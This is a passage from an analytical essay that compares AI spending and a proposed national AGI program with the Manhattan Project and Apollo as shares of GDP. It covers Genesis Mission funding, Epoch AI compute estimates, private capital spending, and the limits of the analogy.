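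As a share of GDP, the funding that followed is far smaller than Apollo's. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed commitments from more than 15 agencies. Even if the agencies spent $5 billion in a single year, that would be about 0.016% of GDP, one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. It would be about 0.07% of federal outlays, compared with 1.0% for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for Apollo.

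The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) gives some of the components. The Energy Department put more than $250 million into research awards. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Private and other partners pledged more than $800 million on top of the federal money. That total may include contributions in kind, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

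Some of the federal money would have gone to research anyway. The Energy Department's early funding for Genesis included $320 million in awards to build a shared AI platform and a $294 million call for research teams. Most of that came from the department's regular appropriations, and some of it went to work that its Office of Science was already funding, according to IFP, a think tank. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, FedScoop reported, and proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The House instead proposed $8.53 billion for the office, according to the House Science Committee. House appropriators also asked for a briefing on how much support Genesis would need, according to AIP. Zhang reported that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to it.

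The Department of Energy now talks about the Genesis Mission in terms closer to the Commission's. Its October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), described grants for "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". But Genesis is still a portfolio, with 297 projects in its first year, and the Commission had asked for one program with one objective.

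### Turning the shares into computing power

Before the Commission made its recommendation, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the two programs' peak shares with his forecast for AI investment. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, put both peaks at 0.4% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today, and forecast that AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of GDP. The $100 billion figure is a little low, since 0.4% of 2024 GDP is $117 billion. The two programs are also weak precedents for his forecast, because 3% is more than seven times their share. His example of British railway building in the 1840s is a better precedent, because it took a far larger part of the economy.

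Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an article for Epoch AI, calculated what the money would buy. They define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the US government starts, that pools private companies' AI resources, and whose investment in computing reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. The share is therefore an assumption based on those two programs, not an estimate of what AGI would cost.

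They take 0.4% of GDP, or $122 billion a year, from the Manhattan Project, and 0.8%, or $244 billion, from NASA as a whole in the Apollo years. The higher sum would require about 3.5% of today's federal budget. They then estimate the largest training run that three years of spending at that rate could support. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the formula is:

training run = 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

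The 0.8 at the start sets aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, and is unrelated to the 0.8% of GDP. The bracket covers the three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing power than the year before. Together these give the equivalent of $779 billion of hardware at first-year prices. Nvidia's H100 chip supplies 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar, so the stock could perform 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and uses 40% of the chips' theoretical capacity. The final doubling comes from using 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

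The result is proportional to spending, so the Manhattan Project's share gives exactly half the Apollo figure, or 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Apollo-era share would therefore pay for a training run about 5,600 times as large, and the Manhattan share one about 2,800 times as large. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts growth in the computing power used to train leading models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the twofold difference between the shares amounts to only about five months of growth.

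For their second estimate, Berg and Ho extrapolate Nvidia's sales and find that American buyers would spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware without any national project. Together with existing equipment, this would provide the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The article's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, lies between the two estimates.

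The two estimates agree because the market was already heading for Apollo-level spending, so a national project would mainly serve to put the chips under one organization. Berg and Ho calculate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year.

They present this as an analysis of what would be physically possible, not a forecast or a recommendation, and they assume political support and ample investment. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that a surge in demand could raise prices, and that developers need time for smaller experiments before a very large training run. They are less worried about electricity, because the project would need 7.4 gigawatts and companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

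The calculation also assumes that spending stays at its peak for three years. NASA came close, with outlays in fiscal 1965 to 1967 totaling 92% of three times the peak. The Manhattan Project's spending from 1943 to 1945 was only 67% of three times the 1944 figure, so a project with the same spending pattern would buy less than half of the 1.2 × 10²⁹.

### AI capital spending as a share of GDP

Private companies have now passed both benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle together made capital investments worth 0.82% of US GDP in 2024, slightly above NASA's peak share. By the second quarter of 2025 the figure was 1.28%. Epoch AI put data center investment in 2025 at more than $300 billion, or about 1% of GDP.

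Spending has risen sharply since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion over the whole year. That is roughly 2.3% of GDP, if GDP has grown by 5% since Berg and Ho's calculation, to about $32 trillion.

National statistics give lower figures for AI itself. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimated AI-related investment inside the United States at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) found that a broader category, business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings, had reached 2.5% of GDP.

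| Measure | Period | Location | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' capital spending (Understanding AI) | 2024 | Worldwide | 0.82% |
| Five companies' capital spending (Understanding AI) | Q2 2025 | Worldwide | 1.28% |
| AI-related investment (Juniewicz) | Q1 2026 | US | about 0.8% |
| All computing infrastructure (Juniewicz) | Q1 2026 | US | about 1.5% |
| Computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings (Klein) | Q3 2026 | US | 2.5% |
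| Four companies' planned capital spending (Fitzgerald) | 2026 | Worldwide | about 2.3% |

Much of the spread depends on what counts as AI. Businesses bought computers long before the boom, and Klein's category averaged 1.3% of GDP from 2009 to 2024. Only the increase since then, about 1.2% of GDP, is plausibly due to AI. Juniewicz similarly projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributes anything above it to AI. This could overstate AI spending if other purchases have also grown, or understate it if companies have cut back on other equipment to pay for AI. The company totals also need correcting because some include other spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses.

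Dividing all the companies' spending by American GDP also exaggerates the American effort, because they build data centers around the world. In estimating sales of networking equipment, Juniewicz assumed that about 70% of the biggest data center companies' investment takes place in the United States. If that share holds for the four companies' 2026 plans, their American spending would be about 1.6% of GDP.

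Even the equipment installed in the United States is largely foreign-made. Klein reports that imports are still surging, and Apricitas points out that many of the computers arriving from Mexico contain Taiwanese chips. GDP counts only what a country produces, so imported chips add to investment but not to GDP. A figure of 2.5% therefore compares spending with output, and does not mean that 2.5% of American output went into data centers. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, spent most of its money on American plants and labor, so its share comes much closer to measuring the domestic resources it used.

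Official statistics, however, understate US GDP because they miss most of the domestic income generated by Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, an overview of its research, estimates that this lowers measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding 0.3% to GDP would barely change any share in the table.

The federal government paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, whereas technology companies are investing their own and borrowed money in AI in the hope of profit. Because these companies compete, some of their spending goes to rival versions of the same thing. If the government took over AI spending of 2.3% of GDP, the cost would equal about a tenth of the current federal budget, more than twice NASA's peak share.

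The peak share for AI spending is also unknown. Historians can identify 1944 as the peak year for the Manhattan Project and fiscal 1966 for Apollo because spending fell afterwards. AI spending was still rising in late 2026, so its highest annual share so far is only a lower bound on its eventual peak.

Some comparisons don't use GDP. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* reports that global AI investment has exceeded the combined inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the International Space Station. Adjusting only for inflation makes the newer spending look larger than it would as a share of GDP, because the economy is much larger now.

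These differences narrow the gap between AI and the two older programs but don't close it. Even the narrowest figure in the table, Juniewicz's 0.8%, is twice the Manhattan Project's share and level with NASA's. The historical shares would now be a modest budget for a new government project. At a GDP of $32 trillion, the Manhattan Project's 0.4% is $128 billion, less than the $135–145 billion that Meta alone plans to invest in 2026.

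### Does the analogy hold?

Spending at the same rate would not by itself make an AGI program resemble the Manhattan Project. Stine's report for Congress, which compared energy research with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, notes that both programs responded to a perceived threat, had a clear goal, and had the government as the customer for the result. New energy technology, by contrast, has to sell in the market.

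An AGI program could meet the first condition even if the Commission's critics are right, because a perceived threat can be enough to mobilize a country. The United States began work on the bomb out of fear that Germany would build one first, though Germany never came close. Whether such a mobilization is wise depends partly on whether the threat is real.

A bigger problem is that an AGI project's goal is less clear. Everyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had landed on the Moon, but the USCC gives two different thresholds for AGI. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A program could reach the first threshold long before the second, so Congress would have no agreed point at which to declare the race won and stop paying.

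The government may also be a less dominant customer for AI than it was for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Kuiken told Axios that both projects were contracts with industry, and contractors did employ more than nine-tenths of the combined NASA and contractor workforce during Apollo. But those companies had almost no other buyer for a plutonium plant or a lunar module. AI companies have a large commercial market, so the government would be one customer among many unless it took control of their computing resources, as Berg and Ho assume it would.

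Wellerstein argues that the Manhattan Project was mostly industrial construction, rather than a group of brilliant scientists solving a problem, as it is usually pictured. If he is right, it is a poor model for a research program whose main obstacle is a lack of ideas.

AI development now also involves heavy construction, which weakens the objection. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and use as much electricity as Seattle, according to Epoch AI. In the same report, Epoch AI projects that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of US generating capacity. Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in its day.

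The resemblance is only partial, though. Computing equipment is the largest expense in an AI data center, so most of the money goes to a few equipment suppliers rather than to construction. Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, whereas the Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people at its peak. The engineers at Oak Ridge knew what their plants had to produce, even when they didn't know which method would work. Nobody has a comparable specification for AGI, and more computing power may not be enough to reach it.

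The Manhattan analogy is also weak on secrecy. Epoch AI calls it "somewhat inapt" because large data centers are hard to hide. Thousands of people from many firms build them, and satellites can spot their cooling equipment. Apollo is a closer model in this respect because NASA carried it out in public.

The most useful part of the analogy may be the priority rating. The Manhattan Project could pay for steel and copper but still needed the authority to have its orders filled first. AI companies face a similar problem, since Klein describes a tight supply of processors and memory. A DX rating could help one government project get equipment ahead of private buyers. But the Commission proposed it broadly for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", and a rating that covers every AI company's orders would do little to put any of them first. The rating would also have little direct force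 over chip factories in Taiwan.
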